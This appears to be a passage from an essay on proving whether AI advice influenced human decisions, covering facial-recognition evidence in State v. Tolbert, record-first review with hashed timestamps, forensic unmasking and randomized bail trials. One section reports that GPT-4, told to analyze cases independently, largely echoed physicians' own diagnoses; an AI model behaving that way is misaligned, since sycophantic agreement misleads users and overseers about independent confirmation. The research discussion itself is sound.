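- In January 2025, the trial judge suppressed the evidence, comparing the fusion center to an anonymous informant. The Record reported that prosecutors appealed within days and said that the ruling had destroyed any reasonable chance of prosecuting the charge.
- In February, an Ohio appeals court refused to order the trial judge to explain the ruling, according to Mealey's' *Court Won't Require Judge To Explain Ruling Excluding AI-Obtained Evidence* (2025).
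- In September, Calabrese (2025), in *State v. Tolbert*, reversed the suppression for a panel of three appeal judges, because the trial judge had never found that the detective made a false or reckless statement, or decided whether the rest of the application was enough for a warrant.
- The trial court then suppressed the evidence again, and the state appealed again. That second appeal was undecided on April 27, 2026, when civil liberties groups filed the ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) in support of Tolbert.

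As in *Murray*, the higher court sent the case back in its September ruling because the trial judge had not made the necessary findings. It did not decide that the search was lawful.

The state argues that the face match was one part of a larger investigation and that the application showed probable cause without it. The detectives had connected the gunman with the building before anyone ran a search, and they had watched the man from the store use its front door. The state says that this door leads only to Apartment 1. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* describes this as an independent source argument, and defines independent source as evidence the police "could have" obtained lawfully by separate means. That definition is too broad, because the police must actually have done so. Calabrese does not mention the doctrine and treats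 the dispute as one about false statements and missing facts.

Tolbert's supporters reply that Clearview never identified anyone. The search used a distant image of a man who seemed to be looking away from the camera, and it returned at least eight photographs of several people. According to the ACLU, the "identification" was the only thing in the application that linked the suspect to Apartment 1 rather than to the rest of a three-story building. The application did not include the detail about the front door. Tolbert's lawyers added that the video from the night of the killing showed the suspect going in and out of a different building, number 363.

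Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Franks v. Delaware*, a judge strikes from a warrant affidavit any false statement that an officer made knowingly or recklessly, then decides whether the rest still amounts to probable cause. This is a problem for the state because the rest doesn't include its best fact about the apartment. That fact appears in Legg's police report, which is dated February 21, the day after the judge signed the warrant.

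The state has a better case on the separate question of what the detectives would have done without Clearview. Like the search parties in *Nix*, the police were already looking in the right place. With the cameras trained on the building, they might well have traced the man to his door and found out who lived there. It is less clear that they would have applied for a warrant that day, or for that apartment. The ACLU points out that the affidavit contained no independent confirmation of the match. Detectives did compare the store's pictures with other images of Tolbert, but they already knew which face the fusion center had picked. The brief cites research in which people choosing a match from such lists were wrong about half the time.

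If an officer in Ohio presents a significant inference as a fact, either deliberately or with conscious indifference, the court suppresses the evidence without asking whether the remaining facts would have been enough. The court considers that question only if the officer was merely negligent. Other same-decision tests have no such rule. Under it, an officer who knowingly hides the AI's part in a decision cannot argue that the AI made no difference.

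### Finding out that AI was involved

The judge who signed the Cleveland warrant saw Clearview's answer without being told that it came from Clearview. The agents in *Murray* had left the bales out of their application altogether, but Legg's application included the machine's conclusion and omitted only its source. The judge therefore could not discount the match for the weaknesses of facial recognition and, if asked, could honestly have said that AI had not affected the decision.

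Tolbert could challenge the search only because the prosecutor eventually disclosed how the police had got his name. Many defendants never find out. The ACLU cites a Washington Post investigation of more than 1,000 cases in 15 states, in which the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about facial recognition. Officials may not know either. In News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*, Cleveland's public safety director said the city was "not using it right now", although one of its detectives had used it in a murder case. Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, ran 975 searches for 158 police agencies in nearly six months and refused to name the agencies.

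The results of a facial recognition search may be gone even when everyone knows the police ran one. In *State v. Archambault* (2024), a Minnesota burglary case that the ACLU attached to its brief, an analyst looked through 20 booking photographs returned by a face search, picked one man as a possible match and did not keep the results. The judge excluded the facial recognition evidence but allowed the prosecution to continue because a separate tip had also named the man. That tip is a much clearer independent source than anything in Tolbert's case.

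In *Elsbury* (2025), a UK tribunal ruled that HMRC must disclose whether it used AI on tax claims. A truthful denial would settle the matter for every taxpayer who suspected that it had. If HMRC confirmed using AI, each of them would still have to find out whether it was used on their own claim and whether it affected the result. McNall voluntarily told the parties in his case whether he had used AI, while noting that judges are not generally obliged to describe their preparatory work.

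In New Jersey, the dispute is now about how much prosecutors must reveal about a facial recognition search. An appeals court ordered them to hand over details in *State v. Arteaga* (2023), and the state's supreme court ruled on the disclosure of facial recognition in June 2026. A defense lawyer who knows only that the police ran a search can ask the detective whether it mattered, but one who also has the list of candidates and knows when the detective opened it can check which parts of the investigation came earlier and which of the detective's reasons repeat the machine's output.

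### Loomis and Evans under the stricter tests

*Murray* and *Allen* apply to these two judges only by analogy, since neither judge broke a rule by seeing the computer's output. The judge in *Loomis* answered the question from *Murray* about what would have happened without the exposure by imagining a report that didn't mention COMPAS. But in *Murray*, a trial judge had to decide whether to believe the agents. The *Loomis* judge made the finding that the score hadn't affected his own decision, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court largely accepted it.

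Justice Marshall, who dissented in *Murray*, would have looked for a fact from before the judge saw the COMPAS pages, such as a note ruling out probation. The opinion mentions no such note, but Loomis's record on parole and probation already existed. If the state had borne the burden of proof by a preponderance of the evidence, that record would probably have been enough to show that the judge would have refused probation anyway, but it would not have shown that the sentence would have been the same length.

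Unlike the bare denial that failed in *Allen*, the Wisconsin judge's denial named the other factors. The judge had also given no account before seeing the score that the later one could contradict. But the judge's emphasis shifted after Loomis challenged the score, from giving it as one of the reasons for refusing probation to describing it only as reinforcement. Both statements could be true, but a court that applied *Allen*'s reasoning would want better evidence than the second statement to prove that the score had made no difference.

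Under *Murray*, the question is whether McNall would have made the same order if he had read the submissions without the summaries. His reasons refer to the parties' own documents, so anyone who has those documents can check that the order was reasonable. The taxpayers had asked for a ruling before he used Copilot, so his motive for taking up the matter is not in doubt. He would have more difficulty under *Allen*, because "entirely mine" is a general denial and he recorded no view of the application before he read the summaries.

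McNall could support the denial point by point if he had kept the summaries. Where a reason in the decision depends on something the summaries omitted, such as the eight missing documents in the invented example, he must have found it in the submissions himself. Where a reason appears in the summaries, its source would remain uncertain, since he might have noticed it anyway. The hardest points to check would be those that appear in the submissions but in neither the summaries nor the decision. McNall may have read them and thought them unimportant, or he may have missed them because Copilot's summaries left them out.

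## Recording the judgment before the advice is shown

McNall could have answered many of these doubts with a short note of his provisional view, written before he opened Copilot's summaries. Record-first review makes such a note routine:

1. Someone other than the reviewer clears the case file of AI output, including scores, highlights and summaries.
2. The reviewer reads the file and writes down a decision, the reasons for it and a level of confidence.
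3. The software locks this record.
4. The reviewer sees the AI's advice.
5. The reviewer keeps the decision or changes it, and the software logs any change with the reviewer's reason.

The file now contains the reviewer's first answer. In case A, it would show "match" before and after the advice, while in case B it would show "no match" and then "match". If the judgment is a number, the locked record provides the first estimate needed to calculate the weight of advice. Prosecutors do something similar when they record a witness's evidence before the witness hears forbidden testimony.

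If the reviewer's first and final decisions agree, the record strongly supports the same-decision claim. It supports the no-influence claim less strongly, because a reviewer can keep the answer "match" but replace weak reasons with better ones from the AI. Comparing the reasons given before and after the advice would reveal some of this influence. If the decisions differ, the organization can't call the final one independent, but it can report both.

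### How forensic scientists came to work this way

Forensic scientists developed the method for a similar problem, and a mistake by the FBI shows why they needed it. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, FBI examiners said they were "100%" certain that a fingerprint from the case belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, but it was someone else's. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) explain in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* that a computer search had listed Mayfield's print as similar, and the examiners compared the two prints side by side without first analyzing the one from Madrid by itself. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that this had probably encouraged circular reasoning, in which an examiner who has seen a feature in the clear print then finds it in the blurred one. The colleagues who checked the match already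 knew the first examiner's answer.

In 2008, Dan Krane and colleagues proposed a remedy for DNA analysis called sequential unmasking. The examiner documents the evidence from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's sample. Afterwards, the examiner can still change any part of the first analysis but must document the change.

Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this was too permissive. Documenting a change, they wrote, "does not eliminate the possibility that such changes arose from bias". Their version, linear sequential unmasking, keeps the same order but limits later revisions. They suggested several possible limits:

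- The examiner can make only a certain number of changes, perhaps a fixed share of the whole analysis.
- The examiner can add to the first analysis but can't delete anything from it.
- The examiner can revise a judgment freely only if they originally recorded low confidence in it. Changing a high-confidence judgment triggers a blind review by another examiner, or the laboratory forbids it.

The first two limits suit fingerprint work, where an analysis consists of many separate features. They are little use to a reviewer who has to answer "match" or "no match", since one change reverses the whole decision. The third limit works well for AI review. If Laura had written "no match" with 55 percent confidence, she could switch to "match" after the advice pointed her to a photograph she had missed. If she had been 95 percent confident, a second examiner would look at the case before her new answer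 counted. But reviewers could avoid the second examiner by recording low confidence every time, so somebody would have to compare their stated confidence with how often they are right.

In 2021, Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka expanded the method to cover work that doesn't involve comparing two samples, such as autopsies and digital forensics. Under the expanded form, a laboratory decides what an examiner sees, and when, by three criteria:

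- biasing power, or how strongly the information pushes towards one conclusion
- objectivity, or how little room it leaves for different interpretations
- relevance, or how essential it is to the task

Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned these criteria into a worksheet that rates information from 1 to 5 on each. Information with high ratings is biasing, subjective and marginal to the task, so the examiner should see it late or never. They give another examiner's conclusion about the same evidence a 4 for biasing power and a 5 for irrelevance, because the second examiner is supposed to provide an independent check. The output of a fingerprint search also gets a 4 for biasing power but only a 3 for irrelevance, because the examiner may need it. An AI system's "likely match" seems closer to another examiner's conclusion, since it answers the question the reviewer is supposed to answer.

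In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) applies the same principle to jurors. He thinks they should listen to an audio recording before they read its transcript.

Somebody still has to decide what to remove from the file, and may get it wrong. In *Letter to the Editor re* (2021), a reply to Dror and Kukucka, Michael Freeman and Ellen Strömmer discuss the pathologist who examined George Floyd's body and declined to watch the video of his arrest first, saying this would avoid bias. They argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are a pivotal starting point for an autopsy and that nobody should hide them from the pathologist. AI output raises the same difficulty. A reviewer may need an AI transcript of a foreign-language call, but doesn't need the AI's opinion that the caller is guilty.

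### Rankings and scores

A computer can influence an expert without recommending anything. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), using automated fingerprint identification systems, which search a database and list the most similar prints in order. They gave 23 examiners 3,680 lists of 15 prints each, a total of 55,200 comparisons, as part of their normal casework, and varied the position of the matching print.

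The correct print's position on the candidate list affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or called it inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to identify the wrong print if it was near the top, even when the correct one was further down the list. The experiment is old, and the effect may differ in size with current systems. A more accurate system would not necessarily reduce it. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, warn that if 95 percent of the matches come first on the list, examiners may pay less attention to the other candidates or skip them.

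Facial recognition systems often attach a confidence score to each candidate. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 members of the public a photograph of a robber beside three possible matches with randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point similarity scale, participants rated the face with the highest score 4.21 on average and the face with the lowest score 3.20. But when asked to identify the robber, the participants who chose a face split almost evenly among the three.

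So the scores influenced how similar the faces looked to people without detectably changing whom they picked. But the participants may not have been very attentive, since only 21 of them made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had seen.

Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates. Investigators could see the scores after recording a decision, and would have to document any change to it. The Dutch police have adopted part of this approach for fingerprints. According to Gibb and Riemen, their examiners finish analyzing the mark from the crime scene before they see any print from the database, and the candidate list doesn't show names. In 2023, the list still showed the computer's scores, although the police were considering hiding them and shuffling the list. A Dutch examiner could therefore prove what they had seen in the mark before the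 computer influenced them, but not what they would have concluded from the comparison without that influence.

Putting information in the right order doesn't always protect the final judgment. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) tested this approach in assessments of whether offenders would reoffend and found that it did not protect against bias from the context of the case. In a reply to critics, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, they still called the expanded form of linear sequential unmasking promising. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) asked people to classify deaths from a single gunshot wound. Participants who saw the autopsy findings first changed their conclusions to fit the background information they received later. Some of those changes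 may have been reasonable, because the autopsy contributes relatively little to that decision.

These results matter a great deal to a laboratory that wants unbiased final conclusions, but less to someone trying to prove what a reviewer thought before seeing the advice, because the first answer stays on file even if the reviewer later abandons it.

### Proving what the reviewer wrote, and when

A first answer is weak evidence if the organization could have rewritten it. A cryptographic hash can rule this out without giving an outsider the case file. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

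Suppose Laura writes, "Case 4417. No match. Confidence 70 percent. The jacket collar is different." Her software generates a long random value, r, joins it to the record and calculates

h = SHA-256(r + record),

where the plus sign means joining the two together. At 10:02 the software sends h, and nothing else, to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result digitally. At 10:05 the AI's advice appears on Laura's screen, and she changes her answer to "match".

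Two years later, a defense lawyer asks what she thought at first. The laboratory hands over the record, the signed timestamp and r. The lawyer recalculates the hash and checks the service's signature. If anyone had changed "No match" to "Match" in the meantime, the new hash would differ from the one the service signed.

The random value keeps the record secret until then. If Laura's form offered only three decisions and a confidence level from 0 to 100, there would be 303 possible records. Without r, anyone who saw h could calculate all 303 hashes almost instantly and find the match. A random value of 128 bits or more makes this guessing hopeless.

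The timestamp proves that Laura's record existed by 10:02, but the only evidence that she first saw the advice at 10:05 is the laboratory's own log. Timestamping the advice as well would not help, because a timestamp proves only that a document existed by a given time, and the advice might be hours older. A stronger arrangement would be to encrypt the advice and have an outside party release the key only after receiving h.

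The laboratory could also cheat by preparing two records, one for "match" and one for "no match", timestamping both and later producing whichever was convenient. The timestamping service couldn't detect this, because it can't read the records. To prevent this, the laboratory could enter each hash in a numbered log that outsiders can inspect, with one entry per reviewer per case. The log would also make it harder to hide an embarrassing record. The laboratory could still claim to have lost r or the record itself, but the entry would show that a first judgment had existed, and a court could ask what had happened to it.

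### What a locked record cannot show

The hash and timestamp establish what Laura wrote and the latest she could have written it, but not that she had received no AI advice by then. She might have asked a chatbot on her phone, or a colleague might have mentioned the system's answer. Google has put AI-written summaries above some search results since 2024, so a reviewer who looks something up may also read an AI's opinion without asking for one. The laboratory can restrict devices and keep logs of its own systems, but it would still have to rely partly on Laura's word.

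A locked record doesn't show that the first judgment took any effort, either. Suppose an AI system returns "no match" in 90 percent of cases, and a reviewer writes "no match" every time without opening the file. The reviewer's first answer will agree with the AI's advice in 90 percent of cases. If the reviewer keeps those answers, the same-decision claim will be true in all of those cases but worthless, because the reviewer never examined the evidence.

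Less extreme reviewers may also save their effort for the second look because they know help is coming. Their first answers would then be worse than if they had decided alone, so the locked record would be a poor estimate of Y(0) and the log would overstate how much the AI changed their judgments. Requiring written reasons helps with both problems, because reviewers can't easily cite a difference in a jacket collar without looking at the photographs.

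The record also cannot show that the case file was neutral. If the system chose 20 photographs out of thousands for Laura to examine, she is still working from a file that the AI assembled, even with its "match" label removed. And if she knows that only cases flagged by the system reach her desk, she knows that the system flagged each case she receives. The organization could mix in cases that the system had not flagged, without telling reviewers which they were. Stewart and Kukucka mention a similar idea for lists of faces, which is to include people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who had already died.

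A reviewer who changes an answer after seeing the AI's advice might have changed it anyway. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached different conclusions 10 percent of the time. Reviewers who have just written down an answer will probably be more consistent than that, but some would still change their minds on a second look without any advice.

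### A trial of both orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if the physician or the AI goes first. In December 2024 and January 2025, they gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians suggested three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

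One group could see a customized GPT-4's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical databases and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI system, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers. The second group's procedure is close to record-first review, but it had no cryptographic lock.

The AI-first group scored 85 percent on average and the AI-second group 82 percent. Physicians using only ordinary resources scored 75 percent, significantly less than either. The 75 percent comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so the researchers could compare these physicians' scores on each case before and after the advice. On the final diagnosis and next steps, their scores rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. A rule against changing the first answer would have prevented the 12 declines but also the 52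 improvements. The researchers could not make this comparison for the AI-first group because it recorded no unaided answers.

### Keeping the AI blind as well

In the trial's AI-second group, the AI received the physician's answers together with the case and was instructed to complete an independent analysis before considering them. Everett and colleagues noticed signs in the transcripts that it had not done so. They took a sample of 58 cases, 29 from each group, and checked how often the AI's list of diagnoses included all three that a physician had proposed.

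The AI's list included all three of the physician's answers in 48 percent of cases when the AI had seen them, and in 3 percent when it had not. For the second figure, the researchers compared the AI's list with answers that physicians in the other group had given to the same case, which suggests how often the two would agree by chance or through sound reasoning. For next steps, the figures were 52 percent and 24 percent. Although the researchers planned this check only after seeing the transcripts, and the sample covered just two of the six patient cases, the first difference, 14 cases to 1, is hard to dismiss.

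Everett and colleagues connect the result with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Sycophancy makes the AI's agreement less valuable, but the physician's first answer is still independent because the physician wrote it before the AI replied. A physician who proposes a wrong diagnosis may find it on the AI's list, feel reassured and keep it. The log would correctly show that the advice had not changed the decision, but a hospital would be wrong to report that two independent opinions agreed.

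Telling the model to ignore the physician's answers was evidently not enough. The safer design gives the AI only the case file, in a session that contains nothing the reviewer has written, and locks the AI's output the same way as the reviewer's record. An auditor could then confirm that each answer was recorded without access to the other.

### The cost of going first

The AI-second order protects the physician's independence, but scores were 3 points higher overall with the AI-first order. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favor of AI-second to 7.6 points in favor of AI-first. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it can't establish that the two orders are equally good.

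The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.026). This deserves some caution because it was one of several secondary results, and because the researchers used a t-test, which normally treats every case as independent, even though each physician completed several. A real difference of that size would matter to patients, since a doctor would act on these parts of the answer.

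The AI-second group also took longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631, though the difference was not significant. Six of its 43 members did not follow the procedure in every case, and some of them pasted in the patient's details without their own answers. Without those six, the group averaged 723 seconds and the difference became significant. An organization that adopts record-first review should probably expect each case to take at least a minute and a half longer, and should have the software enforce the order.

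The AI's copying may explain some of the loss from having it go second. If the system repeated the physicians' ideas, it had fewer new ones to offer, and an AI that had not seen their answers might have helped them more. Everett and colleagues did not test that arrangement. They also used GPT-4, which is far weaker than the models available in late 2026, and a stronger model could make the loss larger or smaller.

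## Comparing exposed reviewers with unexposed ones

Record-first review takes extra time on every case, and it can't be applied to decisions that reviewers have already made after seeing the advice. An organization can still find out how often its AI changes decisions by withholding the advice in randomly chosen cases. Because the cases are chosen at random, a large difference between decisions made with and without the advice almost certainly comes from the advice.

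The method relies on a difference between people and software, which *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) illustrates with loan applications. Engineers can backtest an AI system by running it on old applications to see what it would have recommended, but they can't backtest a loan officer who has already decided with the AI's help. In a withholding trial, the organization therefore runs the AI on every case but hides the output in some of them. It can then count how often people's decisions match advice they never saw.

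### The bail trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how this worked in the Wisconsin bail hearings. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses an arrestee's age and criminal history to score their risk of missing court or committing a new crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the arrestee go on a signed promise to return.

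A court clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and nobody else knew which number was coming next. The judge received a printout with the scores and the recommendation only in even-numbered cases, though staff calculated the scores for odd-numbered cases too. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and anything the lawyers added.

Ben-Michael and colleagues published the results for 1,891 first arrests:

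| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended signature bond, judge agreed | 510 | 543 |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge agreed | 149 | 173 |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge gave signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Tool recommended signature bond, judge set cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Total cases | 943 | 948 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Seeing the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. The standard error is 2.0 points, so the true increase is probably between 2 and 10 points.

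Yet Imai and colleagues reported that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The judge gave a signature bond in 705 cases in each group, or about 75 percent of both. The table shows how both findings can be true. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43.3 percent of cases without seeing the score and in 51.6 percent after seeing it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, agreement rose from 85.1 to 88.6 percent, though that change could be due to chance. The score seems to have led the judge to impose cash bail on some arrestees and spare others, leaving the totals unchanged. An auditor who counted only how many people had to post bail would miss any such effect.

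### How many agreements would have happened anyway

The same-decision claim is about the exposed agreements, in which the judge saw the recommendation and agreed with it. They include both case A, where the judge would have agreed anyway, and case B, where the judge agreed only because of the advice. Without the advice, the judge would agree in cases A and D.

If each letter stands for that case's share of all hearings, and p₁ and p₀ are the agreement rates with and without the advice, then

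p₁ = A + B = 0.755

p₀ = A + D = 0.699

The trial measures p₁ and p₀ but not the four shares behind them. It does limit what they can be. Case A can't exceed 69.9 percent of hearings, because in all of those the unaided judge agrees. Case B can't exceed 30.1 percent, because in all of those the unaided judge disagrees. So the share of exposed agreements that would have happened anyway, A / (A + B), must satisfy

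(p₁ + p₀ − 1) / p₁ ≤ A / (A + B) ≤ p₀ / p₁

The lower limit is (0.755 + 0.699 − 1) / 0.755, or about 60 percent. The upper limit is 0.699 / 0.755, or about 93 percent. The four shares look very different at the two extremes:

| | Advice never pushes the judge away | Advice pushes the judge away as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: agrees either way | 69.9% | 45.4% |
| Case B: agrees only with the advice | 5.6% | 30.1% |
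| Case C: disagrees either way | 24.5% | 0% |
| Case D: agrees only without the advice | 0% | 24.5% |
| Share of exposed agreements that are case A | 93% | 60% |

The truth is probably much closer to the left-hand column. For example, if seeing the advice caused the judge to disagree with it in 5 percent of hearings, which the trial can't confirm, about 86 percent of the agreements in exposed hearings would have happened anyway.

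This uncertainty would matter more with a more persuasive system, because the range could extend both above and below 50 percent. Suppose reviewers agree with the advice in 75 percent of cases when they see it and 54 percent when they don't. The limits are then 39 and 72 percent. The same-decision claim is more likely true than false only if the advice pushes reviewers away in fewer than 16.5 percent of cases. An organization might well persuade a court of that, but its argument would rest on general knowledge of how people react to advice, not on its trial results.

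### Choosing which cases to count

The figure of 60 to 93 percent covers all the exposed agreements, and about three quarters of those are signature bonds, which few arrestees would contest. For someone who has to pay cash bail on the tool's recommendation, only the cases where the tool recommended cash bail are relevant. In those cases, the agreement rate is 51.6 percent with exposure and 43.3 percent without. These rates add up to less than 100 percent, so it is possible that none of the exposed agreements would have happened without exposure. The share that would have happened anyway is between 0 and 84 percent. For recommended signature bonds, it is between 83 and 96 percent.

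The narrower group gives a fairer range than the pooled one, because the tool's recommendation is known and there is no reason to ignore it. An agency defending a cash bail decision would prefer to quote the pooled range, but it could still argue from the narrower one that the claim is more likely true than not. That argument fails only if seeing "cash bail" turns the judge against cash bail in at least 17.5 percent of such hearings. But even on the assumption most favorable to the agency, about one in six of these arrestees would have received a signature bond if the judge hadn't seen the score.

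Narrow groups can also help an organization. Suppose unaided reviewers agree with the AI on 97 percent of a certain type of file and exposed reviewers agree on 98 percent. The limits are then 97 and 99 percent, which strongly supports the same-decision claim in any file of that type. This support comes almost entirely from the unaided rate, because when nearly everyone reaches the same answer alone, the advice can have changed few answers.

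### Sampling error and the single case

All these percentages are subject to sampling error. In the bail trial, allowing for it at the usual 95 percent level widens the pooled range from 60–93 percent to roughly 56–98 percent. Four times as many hearings would halve the added width but would not narrow the original 60–93 percent range, because we never see how the same case would be decided both with and without AI advice.

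Smaller organizations have a more basic problem, which is too few cases. With 100 cases in each group and agreement rates like those in Dane County, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points. A real effect of 5.6 points would usually go undetected, and a manager might report that the AI had no influence when the trial was too small to find any.

Even a very large experiment could have shown Wisconsin only how often COMPAS scores changed sentences, not whether a score changed the sentence in *Loomis*. Sorting cases into narrower groups gets closer to the individual case, but judges also respond to things that nobody records, such as how an arrestee behaves at the hearing, so a score can change the decision for one arrestee and not for another with the same score and charges.

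### When the unaided reviewer has used the AI before

The judge in Dane County saw the tool's scores in about half of the cases. After enough hearings, the judge may have learned roughly what the tool would recommend and begun to think along the same lines even when the scores were withheld. The cases without scores would then no longer show what a judge who had never seen the tool's scores would do.

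Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. They separate several effects that an ordinary trial mixes together. The immediate effect is the effect of getting the AI's help for the first time. The habituation effect compares people who have had help all along with people getting it for the first time. The skilling effect compares people who lose the AI after using it with people who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi define these effects for outcomes, such as a patient's health, but the same comparisons work for agreement with the advice.

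In an invented example, reviewers who have never used the AI agree with its hidden recommendation in 60 percent of cases. Reviewers who use it daily agree in 75 percent of cases when they see the advice and in 70 percent when the organization withholds it. A trial that withholds advice case by case would find a difference of 5 points, but the full effect of introducing the AI is 15 points. The trial misses the other 10 because daily use still influences reviewers when the advice is withheld.

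The right figure depends on what "without the advice" means in the definition of Y(0). A defendant who wants to know whether the printout changed today's decision needs the 5-point figure, while a legislature deciding whether to allow the tool at all needs the 15-point one.

To measure both, Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning reviewers instead of cases. Some reviewers always have the AI, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at staggered dates. This removes the bias but makes the estimates less precise, and it requires more reviewers than many organizations have. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier cases affected later ones and found no sign that they did, but acknowledged that the test may have been too weak to detect an effect. Earlier cases could also have affected later ones in the sepsis experiment, where Sivaraman and colleagues withheld advice on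 one of each physician's cases. A physician who reached that case last had already seen the AI's advice on the others.

A simpler problem is that a judge who gets no printout knows it's missing and might read the police report more carefully as a result.

### Giving judges an AI assistant in Pakistan

A much larger experiment assigned judges to groups. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups:

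- 1,197 got the chatbot and training in how to use it for judicial work.
- 180 got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 took the general course and did not get the chatbot.

The trained judges used the chatbot far more than those who took only the general course. In a district where a typical share of judges had the chatbot and the training, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, a 6.3 percent increase over the average. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases did not rise. Judges with access also wrote opinions containing more text that a detector classified as AI-generated, although the increase was not statistically significant for the trained group.

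None of this measures how often JudgeGPT changed a ruling. The judges were deciding different cases, and the chatbot gave no standard recommendation to compare their rulings with. Appeals are a weak substitute, because losing parties appeal when they think they can win, and they may not know the judge used AI. Mehmood and colleagues could not yet examine whether higher courts reversed more of the decisions, because appeals in Pakistan take years.

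The chat logs bear more directly on independence. In nearly 60 percent of their prompts, the judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, they asked the chatbot for something closer to judging, such as working out the right decision, supplying the reasoning or writing an order with little input. When a judge typed the conclusion into the prompt, the log is a dated record that the judge reached it before the chatbot replied, much like a locked first answer. A later claim of independence would be very hard to believe if the log showed the judge asking the chatbot what to decide.

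The experiment also shows how hard it is to find unexposed reviewers. In the follow-up survey, 55 percent of the judges without JudgeGPT said they frequently used generative AI. Mehmood and colleagues had withheld only JudgeGPT, so these judges could still use other chatbots. Comparing the groups therefore shows the effect of adding JudgeGPT to whatever AI the judges already used. An organization that runs a withholding trial today could easily make the same comparison by accident and underestimate how much AI affects its staff.

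### Why small effects on judges are not proof of independence

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk assessment tools in criminal courts and concluded that the tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. In one laboratory study they cite, people predicted whether someone would reoffend, then saw an algorithm's prediction, and changed their own in only 7 percent of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely on the tools too much, and in Virginia the effect of one tool's recommendations shrank over time. They warn that there are few high-quality studies and most come from the United States.

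The Dane County trial is central to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's argument, and they call its result null. That is right for accuracy, since Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge made mistakes about as often with the score as without it. But advice can correct some decisions and introduce errors into as many others, which changes who goes free without changing overall accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also say that judges who saw the score followed it 70 percent of the time. In the published table, the rate is 75.5 percent for cases where the judge saw the score and roughly 70 percent for cases where the judge did not.

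Their broader conclusion still favors organizations that make same-decision claims, because if a tool's effect is modest, most decisions would have been the same without it. But the 5.6-point rise in Dane County is the difference between case B and case D, so, leaving sampling error aside, the score must have changed the decision in at least 56 of every thousand hearings. The tools in this research are also mostly simple scoring formulas. A language model that gives arguments for its recommendation could well have a larger effect, and the studies of judges don't yet settle whether it does.

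### Separate judgments with a human tie-breaker

An organization can withhold AI advice from reviewers instead of measuring its influence. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, that answer stands. Otherwise, a second person judges the case and settles it.

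The accuracy is easy to calculate if everyone's errors are independent and there are only two possible answers. Let h be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI. The final answer is right in three situations, shown here for h = 0.7 and a = 0.8:

| Situation | Formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First person and AI both right | h × a | 0.560 |
| First person right, AI wrong, second person right | h × (1 − a) × h | 0.098 |
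| First person wrong, AI right, second person right | (1 − h) × a × h | 0.168 |
| Total | | 0.826 |

Two people who are each right 70 percent of the time and an AI that is right 80 percent of the time reach 82.6 percent accuracy together. They need the second person in 38 percent of cases.

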